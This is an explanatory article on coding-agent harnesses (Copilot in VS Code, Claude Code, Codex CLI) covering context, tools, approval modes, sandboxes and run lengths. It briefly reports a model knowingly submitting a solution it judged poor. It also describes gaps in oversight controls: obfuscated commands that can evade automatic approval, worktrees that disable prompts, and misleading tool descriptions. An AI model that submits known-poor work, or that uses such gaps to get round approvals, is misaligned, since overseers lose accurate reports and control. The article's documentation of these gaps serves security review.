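# Coding agents in editors and in the terminal: how GitHub Copilot and standalone agent harnesses differ on long autonomous tasks

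## What a coding agent is made of, and where it can run

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it work on a program. The agent opens and edits files, runs commands and reads their output until it finishes or something stops it. GitHub Copilot started in a code editor, Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI started as command-line programs that a developer can run without opening an editor.

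Developers usually sort these products into two kinds. Users start and supervise an IDE agent inside an editor (an integrated development environment, or IDE), while a terminal agent runs as a command-line program (a CLI) and needs no editor. The distinction matters most on long tasks, where an agent may take hundreds of steps with nobody watching, and small differences in what the model reads or what makes the run stop can add up. The distinction is also rather loose, because it combines several choices that a developer can make separately.

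### The model and the harness

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test by itself. A coding agent also needs a harness, the software around the model that assembles its context, offers it tools, runs its tool calls and determines when to continue or stop. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) describes the harness as a bridge between the editor and the model.

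Context is everything the model receives with a request. In VS Code, that includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the product's makers), the user's message, the layout of the project, the earlier conversation and the results of earlier tool calls. According to VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents*, the model can reason only over what is in its context, so an agent may ignore a relevant file because the file's contents were not included.

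A tool is an operation that the model can trigger through the harness, such as reading a file or running a shell command. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the model writes structured text such as `{"name": "run_in_terminal", "arguments": {"command": "npm test"}}`. The harness checks the inputs, applies any approval rules, runs the command and adds the output to the next prompt.

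### One small bug, step by step

Suppose an online shop has a function that should take 10% off a price but subtracts 10 instead, so that an item at 19.99 costs 9.99. A developer asks the agent to fix the discount bug in `checkout.js`. With the tool names from VS Code's harness, the run might go like this:

1. The harness sends the model the request, the system prompt and the tool definitions. The model answers with a call to `read_file`, and the harness returns the text of `checkout.js`.
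2. The model finds the subtraction and calls `replace_string_in_file` to multiply the price by 0.9 instead. The harness writes the change to disk.
3. The model calls `run_in_terminal` to run the tests. One fails: it expected 17.99 and got 17.991.
4. That failure is now part of the context. The model makes a second edit, which rounds the result to the nearest cent.
5. The model runs the tests again, and they pass.
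6. The model writes a sentence about what it changed and requests no tool, so the run ends.

In the agent loop, the harness repeatedly calls the model, runs the tool calls in its output and returns the results to it. Each pass is a round. A turn is one user message and the agent's full response to it, so the fix above took one turn and six rounds. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of Codex CLI.

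Terms vary, which can mislead anyone comparing limits. In the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building Claude Code's loop into other software, Anthropic uses "turn" for a single pass through that loop. The worked example there, a repair to a file named `auth.ts`, takes four turns, and a cap of two would have ended the run before the first edit.

Round 3 was the most important step in the discount fix. An agent that couldn't run the tests could have stopped after the first edit and written a confident summary while the price was still slightly wrong. The model also doesn't fully control when a run stops. Kasper describes a limit on tool calls in VS Code, a check for cancellation between rounds, and "stop hooks", code that inspects a run as it is about to finish and can push it to continue.

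### The context window and compaction

The model carries nothing over from one round to the next, so the harness must resend the history each time, and the prompt grows. The context window limits this growth. It is the maximum number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) that a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output.

If the first prompt has $P$ tokens and each round adds $r$ more, then round $k$ sends $P + (k-1)r$ tokens, and $n$ rounds send $nP + r\,n(n-1)/2$. The second term grows with the square of the number of rounds. With the illustrative values $P = 10{,}000$ and $r = 2{,}000$, a hundred rounds would send 10.9 million tokens, and the prompt would fill a 200,000-token window at about round 96. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with a window of that size. The session starts with a 4,200-token system prompt that the user never sees.

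Caching avoids most of the repeated computation. Bolin explains that Codex CLI keeps the old prompt as the exact opening of the new one, so the provider can reuse its earlier work and the computation needed to run the model grows linearly rather than quadratically. The match must be exact, so changing the list of tools partway through a session breaks it. An early bug in Codex CLI also broke it by listing the same tools in an inconsistent order.

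Caching doesn't free any space in the window, so harnesses also use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a long session with a summary. Copilot CLI, the terminal version of Copilot, compacts when the conversation nears 95% of the window, according to GitHub (2026). Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and the key pieces of code, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that it may omit detailed instructions from early in the session. If the shop's developer had opened with "don't touch the tax code", compaction could remove that instruction in a long enough session. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a project file, `CLAUDE.md`, whose contents the harness inserts again with every request.

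A six-round fix is too short to need compaction, but a large migration might go through it many times. Any comparison of two agents on such a migration partly measures the quality of their summaries.

### Extensions, tool servers and MCP

Some of an agent's tools are built in, and others come with extensions, the add-ons that a user installs in an editor. With VS Code's *Extension API*, an extension can change the editor's colours, support a new programming language or connect a debugger. It can also contribute tools to the agent. According to VS Code's *Understand tools in AI agents*, these tools become available when the user installs the extension. The user may have installed it for a different purpose.

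Tools can also come from a tool server, a program that provides them to an agent, usually through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server may run on the user's machine or remotely. The harness sends it a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with each tool's name, input schema and, optionally, description. When the model calls one of these tools, the harness sends the server a `tools/call` request and passes the result back to the model. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them without the user naming them, but it recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call.

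Bolin shows a sample of the tool list that is then sent to the model. Codex's own shell tool comes first, with a description and its inputs (the command, the working directory and a time limit). A weather server's tool, `mcp__weather__get-forecast`, appears further down and requires a latitude and a longitude. The model receives it in the same format as the shell tool. The prefix identifies the server, so that tools with the same name on different servers don't collide. The whole list goes into the prompt before the user's message.

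The sample also seems to contain a small mistake. The weather tool's description, "Get weather alerts for a US state", matches neither its name nor its inputs. The protocol can require a valid schema but cannot require an accurate description, and the model relies on the description to choose a tool. A server's developer can therefore mislead an agent by accident or on purpose.

The tool surface is the full set of tools in a request, with their descriptions. It takes up room in the context window before any work begins, so Claude Code at first loads only the names of MCP tools and the servers' instructions, then fetches a tool's full definition when the model needs it. When this deferred loading is off, every connected server adds all its tool schemas to every request.

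### Interface, harness and place of execution

"IDE or terminal" can refer to where the user types the task (the interface), which software runs the loop (the harness), or which machine executes the commands (the place of execution). Products tend to bundle the three, but each can vary independently.

Developers can use Claude Code from a terminal, a desktop app, editor extensions or Slack, and Anthropic describes the underlying agent loop as identical in all of them. By that account, a developer who moves from the terminal to the editor extension on the same laptop changes the interface and little else.

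A user can choose between harnesses within the same editor. VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* describes a menu for picking Copilot, Claude or Codex before sending the first prompt. The editor, laptop and project folder stay the same, but the available tools, commands and approval settings may differ.

A Copilot session that starts in VS Code can run its commands in a local folder, on a remote machine, inside a container (an isolated environment with its own installed software), or in the cloud. VS Code's menu of harnesses is confusing because it also lists "Cloud", although cloud sessions use the Copilot harness, according to VS Code's *Understand agent harnesses*. "Local", in the same menu, means an older harness that VS Code is retiring in favour of one that Copilot's products share. The label doesn't indicate where the work happens, since the other harnesses can run on the user's machine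 too.

The model is a separate choice. A user who selects a Claude model in a Copilot session still has the Copilot harness, and the model may run on a distant server even when every command runs on the laptop. Kasper reports that VS Code's harness gives Claude models one editing tool (`replace_string_in_file`) and GPT models another (`apply_patch`), and that the system prompt differs even between versions of Claude. Changing the model can therefore change the tools and instructions within the same harness, so a test meant to vary only the model may vary those too.

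The survey *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a terminal agent by how its work advances, regardless of its interface. The agent must make progress mainly by running commands, the output must shape its later actions, and removing the terminal must change its core behaviour. An agent in VS Code that spends an afternoon compiling and testing therefore qualifies, while a command-line program that only forwards requests to another service does not. This definition is good for describing how an agent works but less useful for telling products apart, because Copilot in VS Code and Claude Code would both qualify on the same repair job. The everyday sense of a command-line program that needs no editor works better for distinguishing products.

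### History to early 2026

Copilot began as autocomplete. On 29 June 2021, GitHub launched a technical preview that suggested whole lines or functions as the user typed (GitHub, 2021). Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported that this first version was a VS Code extension available to a small group of testers.

Copilot's agent mode and Claude Code were released within three weeks of each other. On 6 February 2025, GitHub put agent mode into public preview in VS Code Insiders, the editor's early-release build (GitHub, 2025). Agent mode let Copilot run terminal commands and correct its own errors. The VS Code team published a fuller introduction, *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)* (Nikolic, 2025), on 24 February. Anthropic released Claude Code the same day as a limited research preview (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). Anthropic's announcement, also titled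 *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, reported that in early tests the tool finished, in a single pass, tasks that would normally take 45 minutes or more by hand. OpenAI launched Codex CLI in April.

Copilot then moved beyond the editor in two steps. On 19 May, GitHub (2025) previewed the Copilot coding agent. The user assigns it an issue (a task ticket on GitHub), and it works in a cloud environment on GitHub Actions, the company's automation service, then asks for a review. The name is easily confused with "agent mode", and GitHub (2025) later published an explainer on the difference. Agent mode worked synchronously in the editor, while the coding agent worked asynchronously, leaving the user free to do something else, and delivered its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes.

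As a second step, GitHub (2025) brought Copilot to the terminal. It released Copilot CLI in public preview on 25 September and said the tool would do nothing without the user's explicit approval. (This was separate from `gh-copilot`, an older command-line add-on that GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of gh-copilot CLI extension* scheduled to end on 25 October.) Copilot CLI reached general release on 25 February 2026. By then it had an autopilot mode that works through a task without stopping for approval, and users could type `&` before a prompt to send the job to the coding agent in the cloud.

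## GitHub Copilot in VS Code: from the editor window to a separate process

When Copilot CLI reached general release in February 2026, Copilot's agent in VS Code still used its own harness, built into the editor. Microsoft now calls this the Local harness and plans to remove it in February 2027. Its replacement, the Copilot harness, shares its core with Copilot CLI and runs outside the editor window. "Copilot in VS Code" can therefore mean two rather different systems, and most measurements from before October 2026 probably describe the Local harness.

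### The Local harness

Kasper's May 2026 account of VS Code's harness describes the Local one. Besides the usual system prompt, user's message and session history, that harness sent the model information the developer hadn't typed: the project's languages and frameworks, the files open in the editor, custom instructions and memory from earlier sessions.

If the online shop's developer asks for the discount fix while `tax.js` is open in another tab, the prompt may mention `tax.js`, even though the file is unrelated to the bug. This might help the model or distract it, and a colleague who types the same request with other tabs open sends a different prompt. The mention of `tax.js` is a harmless example of a hidden payload, which is any tool, instruction or context that reaches the model although neither the user nor the evaluator chose it for the task.

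The Local harness rebuilt the prompt in every round, so if the model edited a file in round 3, the prompt in round 6 reflected the edit. The available tools could also change between requests. VS Code enables some tools only for certain models, users can switch tools off, and a custom agent (a role that the user defines in an `.agent.md` file) can restrict the model to a few of them. Rebuilding keeps the prompt current, but a change to the tool list breaks prompt caching, which can be expensive on a long task.

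The tool-call limit also mattered more on long tasks, because it could interrupt a run even when the run was going well. A team could use a stop hook to keep a run going, for example by running the test suite whenever the model was about to finish and sending it back to work if a test failed. When the history grew too long, the harness compacted it.

Much of the effort behind the Local harness went into fitting it to particular models. It has separate editing tools for Claude and GPT models. Kasper reports that Gemini models need reminders to call tools instead of describing the calls, and that they break on "orphaned" tool calls in the history. Some models do better with a short system prompt, while others need long, structured instructions. Model providers often give the VS Code team unreleased versions so that it can adjust the harness before launch.

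The team also benchmarks changes to the harness. When someone proposes a change to a core tool or the system prompt, an automated process can build that version of the agent, test it and post a link to the results before the change is merged. A replacement harness needs its own tuning for every model, so moving to the Copilot harness could change a user's results even if they keep the same model and type the same prompts.

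### Why closing the window stopped the work

VS Code runs extensions in a process called the extension host, which keeps their code separate from the core editor. Copilot Chat was an extension, so the Local harness ran there too. Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh (2026) explain in *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* that this tied the agent to a single editor window. Closing the window stopped the harness and the agent's work.

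This hardly mattered for the six-round discount fix, but a migration might take all afternoon. The developer had to keep the window open until it finished and couldn't continue the session in another interface. If they accidentally closed the window halfway through, the edits so far would stay on disk, leaving the project half-migrated. A busy extension could also delay the agent because both ran in the same process. In late 2025, Microsoft let users close a chat and leave it running in the background, but the window still had to stay open.

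None of this depended on the model's ability to stay on task. If Copilot sessions from this period look short, that may be partly because people were unwilling to leave a window open for longer.

### The Agent Host and its protocol

On 26 August 2026, the VS Code team introduced the Agent Host, a separate process that runs the harness and owns its sessions. An editor window became a client that displays a session and sends the user's requests to the host. The Agents window, where a developer can manage sessions from several projects, is another client. All these windows on one machine connect to the same host.

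The host and its clients communicate through the Agent Host Protocol (AHP), which had reached version 1.0 by late October, according to Microsoft's *VS Code Wrapped* (2026). Microsoft drew on its experience with the Language Server Protocol, which lets one program for analysing a language such as Python serve many editors. AHP lets several clients observe and steer the same session, whereas most agent protocols connect one client to one agent.

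Suppose the shop's developer starts a migration on an office machine, then follows it in a browser from home. The exchange might go like this:

1. The browser connects, and the host sends it a snapshot of the session's current state.
2. The model asks to run `npm install`. The host adds the pending request to the session's state and sends the update to both clients, which show the same approval prompt.
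3. The developer approves the command in the browser. The browser displays the approval at once and sends it to the host.
4. The host places the approval in sequence with any other actions and passes it to both clients, so the prompt also disappears from the editor in the office. The command runs.
5. The browser loses its connection for ten minutes. When it reconnects, the host sends either the updates it missed or a fresh snapshot.

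If two people act at the same moment, both clients adopt the host's ordering, because the host holds the authoritative copy of the session.

Anyone can write a client, and Lourens and colleagues list libraries for this in Rust, TypeScript, Kotlin, Go and Swift. A developer can start a standalone host with the command `code agent host`. By default, it accepts connections only from the same machine and requires a token, according to Microsoft's *Agent Host architecture*. The token matters because a connected client can approve tool calls as well as watch them.

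AHP standardises only what the clients see. Each harness still reasons, manages context and calls tools in its own way, so two sessions that look alike in VS Code may behave quite differently.

### Copilot, Claude and Codex in one editor

The Copilot harness uses the Copilot SDK, a kit that GitHub develops for building on its agent. GitHub describes the harness as a single shared component that also powers Copilot CLI, the GitHub Copilot app and Copilot code review. Microsoft says it created the harness by combining the Local harness with Copilot CLI's. The new harness doesn't include everything from both, however, as Copilot sessions don't have every built-in or extension-provided tool, according to VS Code's guide to choosing a harness.

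According to the same guide, a shared runtime doesn't guarantee identical tools, models, permissions or customisations across Copilot's products. Comparing Copilot in VS Code with Copilot CLI would now mostly test those differences and the interface, whereas before the change it would have compared two separate agent loops.

Copilot is making the same move in other editors. In June, Microsoft (2026) began making Copilot CLI the default harness in GitHub Copilot for JetBrains editors and said it might later deprecate the local harness there. *Copilot in Visual Studio Just Got a Major Upgrade* (Abo Sheasha, 2026) announced that Copilot Chat in Visual Studio, a separate product from VS Code, also moved to the Copilot SDK in November. Both announcements promised better results on coding tasks.

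Users can also run other companies' agents in VS Code. The Claude harness loads Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK inside the Agent Host, where an adapter translates its events into AHP. Claude keeps its own agent loop and features such as slash commands and hooks. Codex runs through OpenAI's extension or, experimentally, through the Agent Host. Copilot subscribers can use both agents, though they need the Pro+ plan for the experimental Codex route. Users can instead connect with a key or account from the provider.

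One session can contain chats on different harnesses. A user could ask Claude to review a plan that Copilot wrote, according to the November release notes reproduced in Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes*. A Local session can also hand its history to Copilot, Claude or Codex, but sessions on those three can't hand off to another harness.

### From new default to deprecation in three weeks

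Microsoft moved quickly once the Agent Host was in place:

| Date | Change in VS Code |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2026 | The team introduces the Agent Host, which is already on in the stable version |
| 14 October 2026 | Version 1.142 includes a temporary setting with which administrators can keep Local as the default |
| 21 October 2026 | Version 1.143 makes the Copilot harness the default for new sessions |
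| 11 November 2026 | Version 1.146 deprecates the Local harness and freezes its features |
| February 2027 | Microsoft is due to remove the Local harness and the temporary setting |

The October dates come from Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.142* and the release listing on its *VS Code Blog*. *Visual Studio Code 1.146* announces the deprecation and lists three advantages of the Copilot harness: it behaves more consistently across Copilot products, keeps sessions running in the background, and enforces an organisation's sandbox and permission rules. Retiring Local presumably also spares the team from tuning two harnesses for every new model.

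### What still has to stay open

A Copilot session no longer needs the window in which it started, but it still needs some process to keep running. Which one depends on where the session runs:

| Session | Where the agent loop runs | What must stay running |
|---|---|---|
| Local harness | Extension host | The editor window |
| Copilot harness on the user's machine | Agent Host, managed by desktop VS Code | The VS Code application |
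| Copilot harness on a remote machine | Agent Host on that machine | The machine and the host process |
| Cloud session | Managed cloud environment | Nothing on the user's machine |

A developer who closes the shop's folder can therefore return later to a finished migration, but if they quit VS Code, they shouldn't expect the work to have continued. On a remote machine, a user may be able to reconnect to a session after the machine has been off, but Microsoft notes that this doesn't mean the agent worked in the meantime.

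Some tools also still depend on an editor window, which can contribute tools to a session, such as a browser or a tool from an installed extension. The Agent Host adds their definitions to the session and sends each call back to the window that supplied the tool. If a window disconnects, the session continues without that window's tools. An agent that has been testing the shop's checkout page through a window's browser tool could keep editing code after the developer closes that window, but it could no longer check the page. On a long task, this is worse than an outright stop in one respect, because nobody may notice the missing checks until the end.

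Cloud sessions avoid the first problem because they run the Copilot harness on GitHub's infrastructure. The developer can close the laptop and continue the same session from VS Code, Copilot CLI, the Copilot app, GitHub's website or its mobile app. The feature is experimental, and when a user turns it on, it replaces the older Copilot agent on GitHub Actions for new cloud sessions in the Agents window.

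A cloud session has its own workspace and tools, and turning the feature on doesn't move local files or conversations into it, so it is a poor substitute for a local session that depends on the developer's own setup. The service also controls how long the environment lasts, so a saved conversation may still be available after the agent's environment is gone. A developer can instead register their own machine with GitHub and reach its sessions from the same apps, but the machine then has to stay on.

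### Approval modes and Autopilot

An approval mode determines which actions an agent may take without asking the user. On a long task, one unanswered approval request can hold up the work for hours, so this setting can matter as much as where the harness runs.

VS Code added a menu of approval modes on 9 March 2026. Visual Studio Magazine (2026) tried out its three levels, which were Default Approvals, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. The choices have since changed. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists these for the Copilot harness:

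- Manual permissions, the default, follow the user's approval rules and ask about any action that the rules don't cover.
- With Assisted permissions, a language model judges each tool call and refers the ones it doesn't approve to the user.
- Allow all runs every tool call without asking.

Autopilot is now a separate mode in the Copilot harness, though it remains a permission level in Local. It approves all tool calls, retries after errors and answers questions for the developer that would otherwise block progress, such as whether to migrate the tax code as well. The agent keeps working until it decides the task is complete. In an experimental version, a second, smaller model makes that decision.

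Microsoft's documentation isn't entirely consistent about whether approval prompts still appear in Autopilot. *Secure development with AI in VS Code* describes Autopilot as controlling continued work and not the permission level, which could suggest that they do. Anyone testing Autopilot should record both the Autopilot setting and the permission level, and check whether the agent ever stops to ask for approval.

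The user can also change the approval mode without meaning to. In the Agents window, a session can work in a Git worktree, a separate copy of the project based on its committed code. Worktree sessions always use Allow all, so a developer who picks a worktree as a precaution also turns off the approval prompts. The copy keeps the agent's edits out of the developer's working files, but according to VS Code's guide to harnesses, it doesn't restrict commands, network access or access to files elsewhere.

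Manual permissions also have gaps. VS Code checks each part of a terminal command, so `git status && rm -rf build` should prompt the user because of the deletion, even if a rule allows `git status`. A rule set to `false` makes VS Code prompt for approval but doesn't block the command. In the Copilot harness, the runtime can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before checking the user's rules, so even a command with a `false` rule may run without a prompt. Microsoft calls automatic terminal approval a convenience, not a security boundary, partly because obfuscated commands can evade it.

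A sandbox restricts the files and network addresses that terminal commands can reach, even under Allow all and Autopilot. It doesn't cover every tool, and it is still in preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows. For an unattended run, Allow all with a sandbox seems safer than Allow all in a worktree, though a developer can use a sandbox and a worktree together.

Approvals can also last longer than a developer expects. Closing the window doesn't withdraw them, so a command allowed "in this session" on Monday can still be allowed when the developer resumes the session on Thursday. "Always Allow" saves the approval for future sessions on the same Agent Host. Remote hosts keep their own approvals, so the same agent may ask for approval more or less often on a different machine.

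### What administrators can enforce

A company may want to require a sandbox or forbid Allow all, and its choice of harness determines whether it can:

| Harness | Approval choices | Company sandbox and permission rules |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Manual, Assisted or Allow all, with Autopilot as a separate mode | The harness enforces them |
| Local | No Assisted option, and Autopilot is a permission level | The harness doesn't enforce rules that depend on the Copilot runtime |
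| Claude | Edit automatically, Request approval or Plan | VS Code disables the harness unless an administrator permits it |
| Codex (direct integration) | Default Permissions, Auto-Review or Full Access | VS Code disables the harness unless an administrator permits it |

Enforcement is a stronger argument for the Copilot harness than consistency between products. With Local, the agent could ignore an administrator's rules. With Copilot, if a company requires a sandbox and a machine can't run one, VS Code blocks the agent's terminal commands and explains why. Cornelißen (2026), in the German trade report *VS Code schaltet Local Harness im Februar ab*, adds that the sandbox isn't enabled automatically, so a company that only changes harness gains little.

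Company controls still have gaps. In November, Microsoft gave a company's list of approved tool servers precedence over its registry of servers, but only for servers that VS Code starts, not those that the Agent Host manages. The temporary setting that keeps Local as the default also prevents the automatic switch to Copilot, even where a company's sandbox or permission rules would have triggered it. VS Code's guide tells administrators to review the security impact before using this setting.

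Hooks also need checking during the move, because companies may use them to block particular actions. VS Code doesn't convert Local hooks automatically, and some tools have new names. For example, `runSubagent` becomes `task`. A hook that blocks a tool by its old name could load without an error but fail to block the tool.

### The dispute over removing the Local harness

Cornelißen reports on a GitHub thread in which some users ask Microsoft to keep the older harness, Local, as an optional extension. They miss reviewing changes file by file and working on several repositories at once, and they find the Copilot harness slower. They also want their own API keys and local models to work reliably before Local is removed. The VS Code team replied that it was using their comments to develop the Copilot harness, but didn't address the request to keep Local.

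Microsoft had already responded to some of these complaints. Its *Visual Studio Code 1.143* reports that users' accounts of long waits helped the team reduce delays caused by tool servers that never finished loading their tools. That fix would help people with a faulty server, but it doesn't show whether the harness is slower for everyone else.

The same release let users mark individual files as reviewed with a "Keep" button, and the 4 November notes describe both keeping and undoing changes, as in Local. File review was still among the objections that Cornelißen reported on 17 November. The complaint may partly reflect how people work. Moving the agent to a separate process lets a session continue without the window, which is worth the drawbacks for someone who leaves an agent on a migration overnight but of little use to someone who approves each edit in an open window.

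Developers can use their own API keys or local models with the Copilot harness only through an experimental feature. Cornelißen notes that this particularly affects teams in Germany, Austria and Switzerland that avoid cloud models or GitHub accounts for privacy reasons. Unless Microsoft finishes the feature by February, these teams will lose the stable support they have now. One alternative is Cline, a VS Code extension with its own agent that doesn't depend on Copilot.

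On 18 November, a week after the deprecation, the VS Code team published Brigit Murtaugh's defence of the decision, *The Copilot harness: Building on a shared foundation*. Murtaugh had co-written the post that introduced the Agent Host. The blog's summary describes the move as "guided by data and user feedback". Local is still due to be removed in February 2027, and Microsoft has asked organisations to report any workflow or integration that prevents them from leaving it before then.

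## Claude Code and Codex CLI: agents that run without an editor

Claude Code and Codex CLI never depended on an editor window. A developer opens a terminal in the project folder, types `claude` or `codex`, and describes the task. Each harness is an ordinary program, so it can run on a laptop, on a server with no screen, or as a step in an automated build. Closing the terminal usually stops the agent, just as closing the window stopped Copilot's Local harness. However, developers have long used programs such as `tmux` to keep a terminal session running after the window closes.

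### A few tools and a shell

Both products have few built-in tools. Codex has tools for running shell commands, editing files and keeping a plan, and Claude Code adds separate tools for reading and searching files. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes Codex as a simple loop that takes one action after another. Claude Code's main loop is similar, but Claude Code can also start helper agents.

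Much of what these agents can do comes from the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A command normally runs with the permissions of the account that started it. If the shop's developer is logged in to GitHub, has a key for the web server and keeps the database password in a settings file, the agent can push code, log in to the server and query the database without a dedicated tool for any of them. Bin and colleagues add that the shell returns its results as text, such as error messages and exit codes, which suits a language model better than having to infer the same information from a screen.

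This reach makes it hard to restrict an agent one tool at a time. If a team disables the editing tool but leaves the shell, the agent can still change `checkout.js` with `sed -i`, which edits files in place. The same is true of Copilot in VS Code, which also has a terminal tool.

### Runs with nobody at the keyboard

A headless run has no interface and no user present. The command `claude -p "run the tests and fix any failures"` starts Claude Code, prints the result and exits. `codex exec` does the same for Codex, so a script can start either agent every night. Since nobody can answer questions during the run, the developer has to set the agent's permissions beforehand.

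The model sometimes offers to do more work even when no user is there to reply. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex without a user, many runs ended with a short report and an offer such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." In an overnight migration, the agent could stop this way with the last step undone.

The main agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent loop with its own context. Suppose the migration needs a list of every file that uses the old payment library, and the search produces 60,000 tokens of output. If a subagent does the search and returns a 1,000-token list, the main agent's prompt grows by only 1,000 tokens, but the main agent can't see anything the list leaves out. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source terminal agent in which each subagent starts with an empty history and sees only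 the tools on its own tool list.

Hooks let a team enforce rules without relying on the model to remember them. OpenDev can run a script before each tool call and pass it the call's details. The script can change the inputs, or block the call by exiting with code 2. A team could use this to block commands that name the production database, although a hook catches only what its author thought to check for.

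Users can also install hooks as part of a plugin. OpenAI's study of Codex use, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), describes skills, which are folders of instructions for recurring jobs, and plugins, which can bundle skills with hooks and tool server settings. Installing a spreadsheet plugin might therefore add a tool server to a later coding session, so hidden payloads can reach terminal agents as well. The share of weekly Codex users who invoked a skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June.

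Both makers have added ways to start or prolong work without a new prompt. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, an overview on Addy Osmani's website, lists `/background`, `/loop` and `/schedule` among Claude Code's commands, and Automations and Goal mode among Codex's features. Goal mode lets Codex CLI keep working in a loop instead of stopping after one turn. The mode reached general release on 21 May 2026, according to a post on Daniel Vaughan's Codex blog, also titled *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026).

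### Keeping track of a task for hours

Because compaction can drop details that a large migration still needs, it helps if the agent also keeps notes on disk. The work might go like this:

1. The agent writes a plan to `MIGRATION.md`, with one line for each module of the shop.
2. It migrates the first module, runs the tests, commits the change with Git and ticks off the line.
3. When it reaches the tax module, it finds a problem that needs a human decision. It records the reason in the file and moves on.
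4. The history nears the limit, and the harness replaces it with a summary that doesn't mention the tax module.
5. The agent reads `MIGRATION.md` again, finds the reason and leaves the tax module alone.

If the process crashes overnight, a new session can start from the file and the last commit. This depends on the agent writing down the right things and rereading them at the right time.

OpenDev automates part of it. Its compaction progressively shrinks older tool results, and it saves project knowledge for later sessions. Bui also describes "instruction fade-out", in which the model follows its original instructions less closely as a session gets longer. OpenDev counters this by inserting short reminders when they are relevant, instead of relying on the system prompt alone.

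Notes can also hinder an agent. Claude Code and Codex both prompt the model to use to-do lists on long tasks. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code and identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach. METR suggests the model may tend not to untick finished items.

### Approval modes and sandboxes

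Claude Code and Codex CLI both offer approval modes and a sandbox but rely on them to different degrees. The operating system enforces the sandbox, so a test script cannot overwrite a file outside the permitted folders, even if nobody has read the script.

By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The user can let it edit files without asking, or choose a plan mode in which it explores the project and proposes changes but doesn't make them. The `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag turns on a mode that skips the permission prompts. The sandbox for shell commands is a separate option.

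Codex CLI relies more on its sandbox. In its usual mode for a project under version control, the agent can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but those commands have no network access. It asks for approval to go beyond these limits. Full Access removes both the prompts and the sandbox. A user can also keep the sandbox and tell Codex never to ask, in which case a blocked action fails.

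The table shows the terminal agents' settings as of early 2026, alongside the late-2026 settings for Copilot in VS Code:

| Product | Default behaviour | How to run without prompts | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks the user to approve actions | Skip permissions | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Works freely inside the sandbox and asks to go beyond it | Never ask (keeps the sandbox) or Full Access (removes it) | On by default |
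| Copilot in VS Code | Follows the user's approval rules and asks about the rest | Allow all or Autopilot | Optional, and still in preview or experimental |

If the developer starts the migration with default settings and leaves it running overnight, Claude Code might stop at its first edit. Codex could get through several modules, then stop when it needs to download a package with `npm install`. This difference comes from the settings, so anyone comparing unattended runs has to set equivalent permissions or report that they used the defaults.

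### How long the agents run

In its autonomy study, published in February 2026, Anthropic timed each turn in interactive Claude Code sessions until the agent finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell to about 42. The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

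People also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to users watching the work and stepping in when necessary instead of approving each step. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

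Claude Code often ended a turn itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). A harness that answers such questions for the user, as Copilot's Autopilot does, could produce longer runs with the same model, but some of its answers might be wrong.

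Anthropic's study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes over 100. A prompt from a novice in the subject typically led to about five actions, while one from an expert led to twelve.

The June study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so it misses the headless runs where long unattended work seems most likely. It also includes Claude Code on the web and in a desktop app, so its figures can't be used to isolate the effect of the terminal.

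OpenAI's figures look much larger. Johnston and colleagues report that the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns totaling 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to nearly three agents running around the clock. But these totals include all of a user's turns in a day, even parallel ones, so 2.5 hours could be two hundred 45-second turns. The study also counts gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses as active time, which could include some waiting for the user, and it excludes batch scripts.

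OpenAI's staff are also unusual in having no limits on how much AI they use. Outside the company, run times were much lower, and roughly two thirds of users never had two agents working at once during the week studied.

### METR's time horizon

A long run doesn't necessarily mean a difficult task. An agent can spend all night failing to fix the discount bug, or finish a hard task in minutes. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time.

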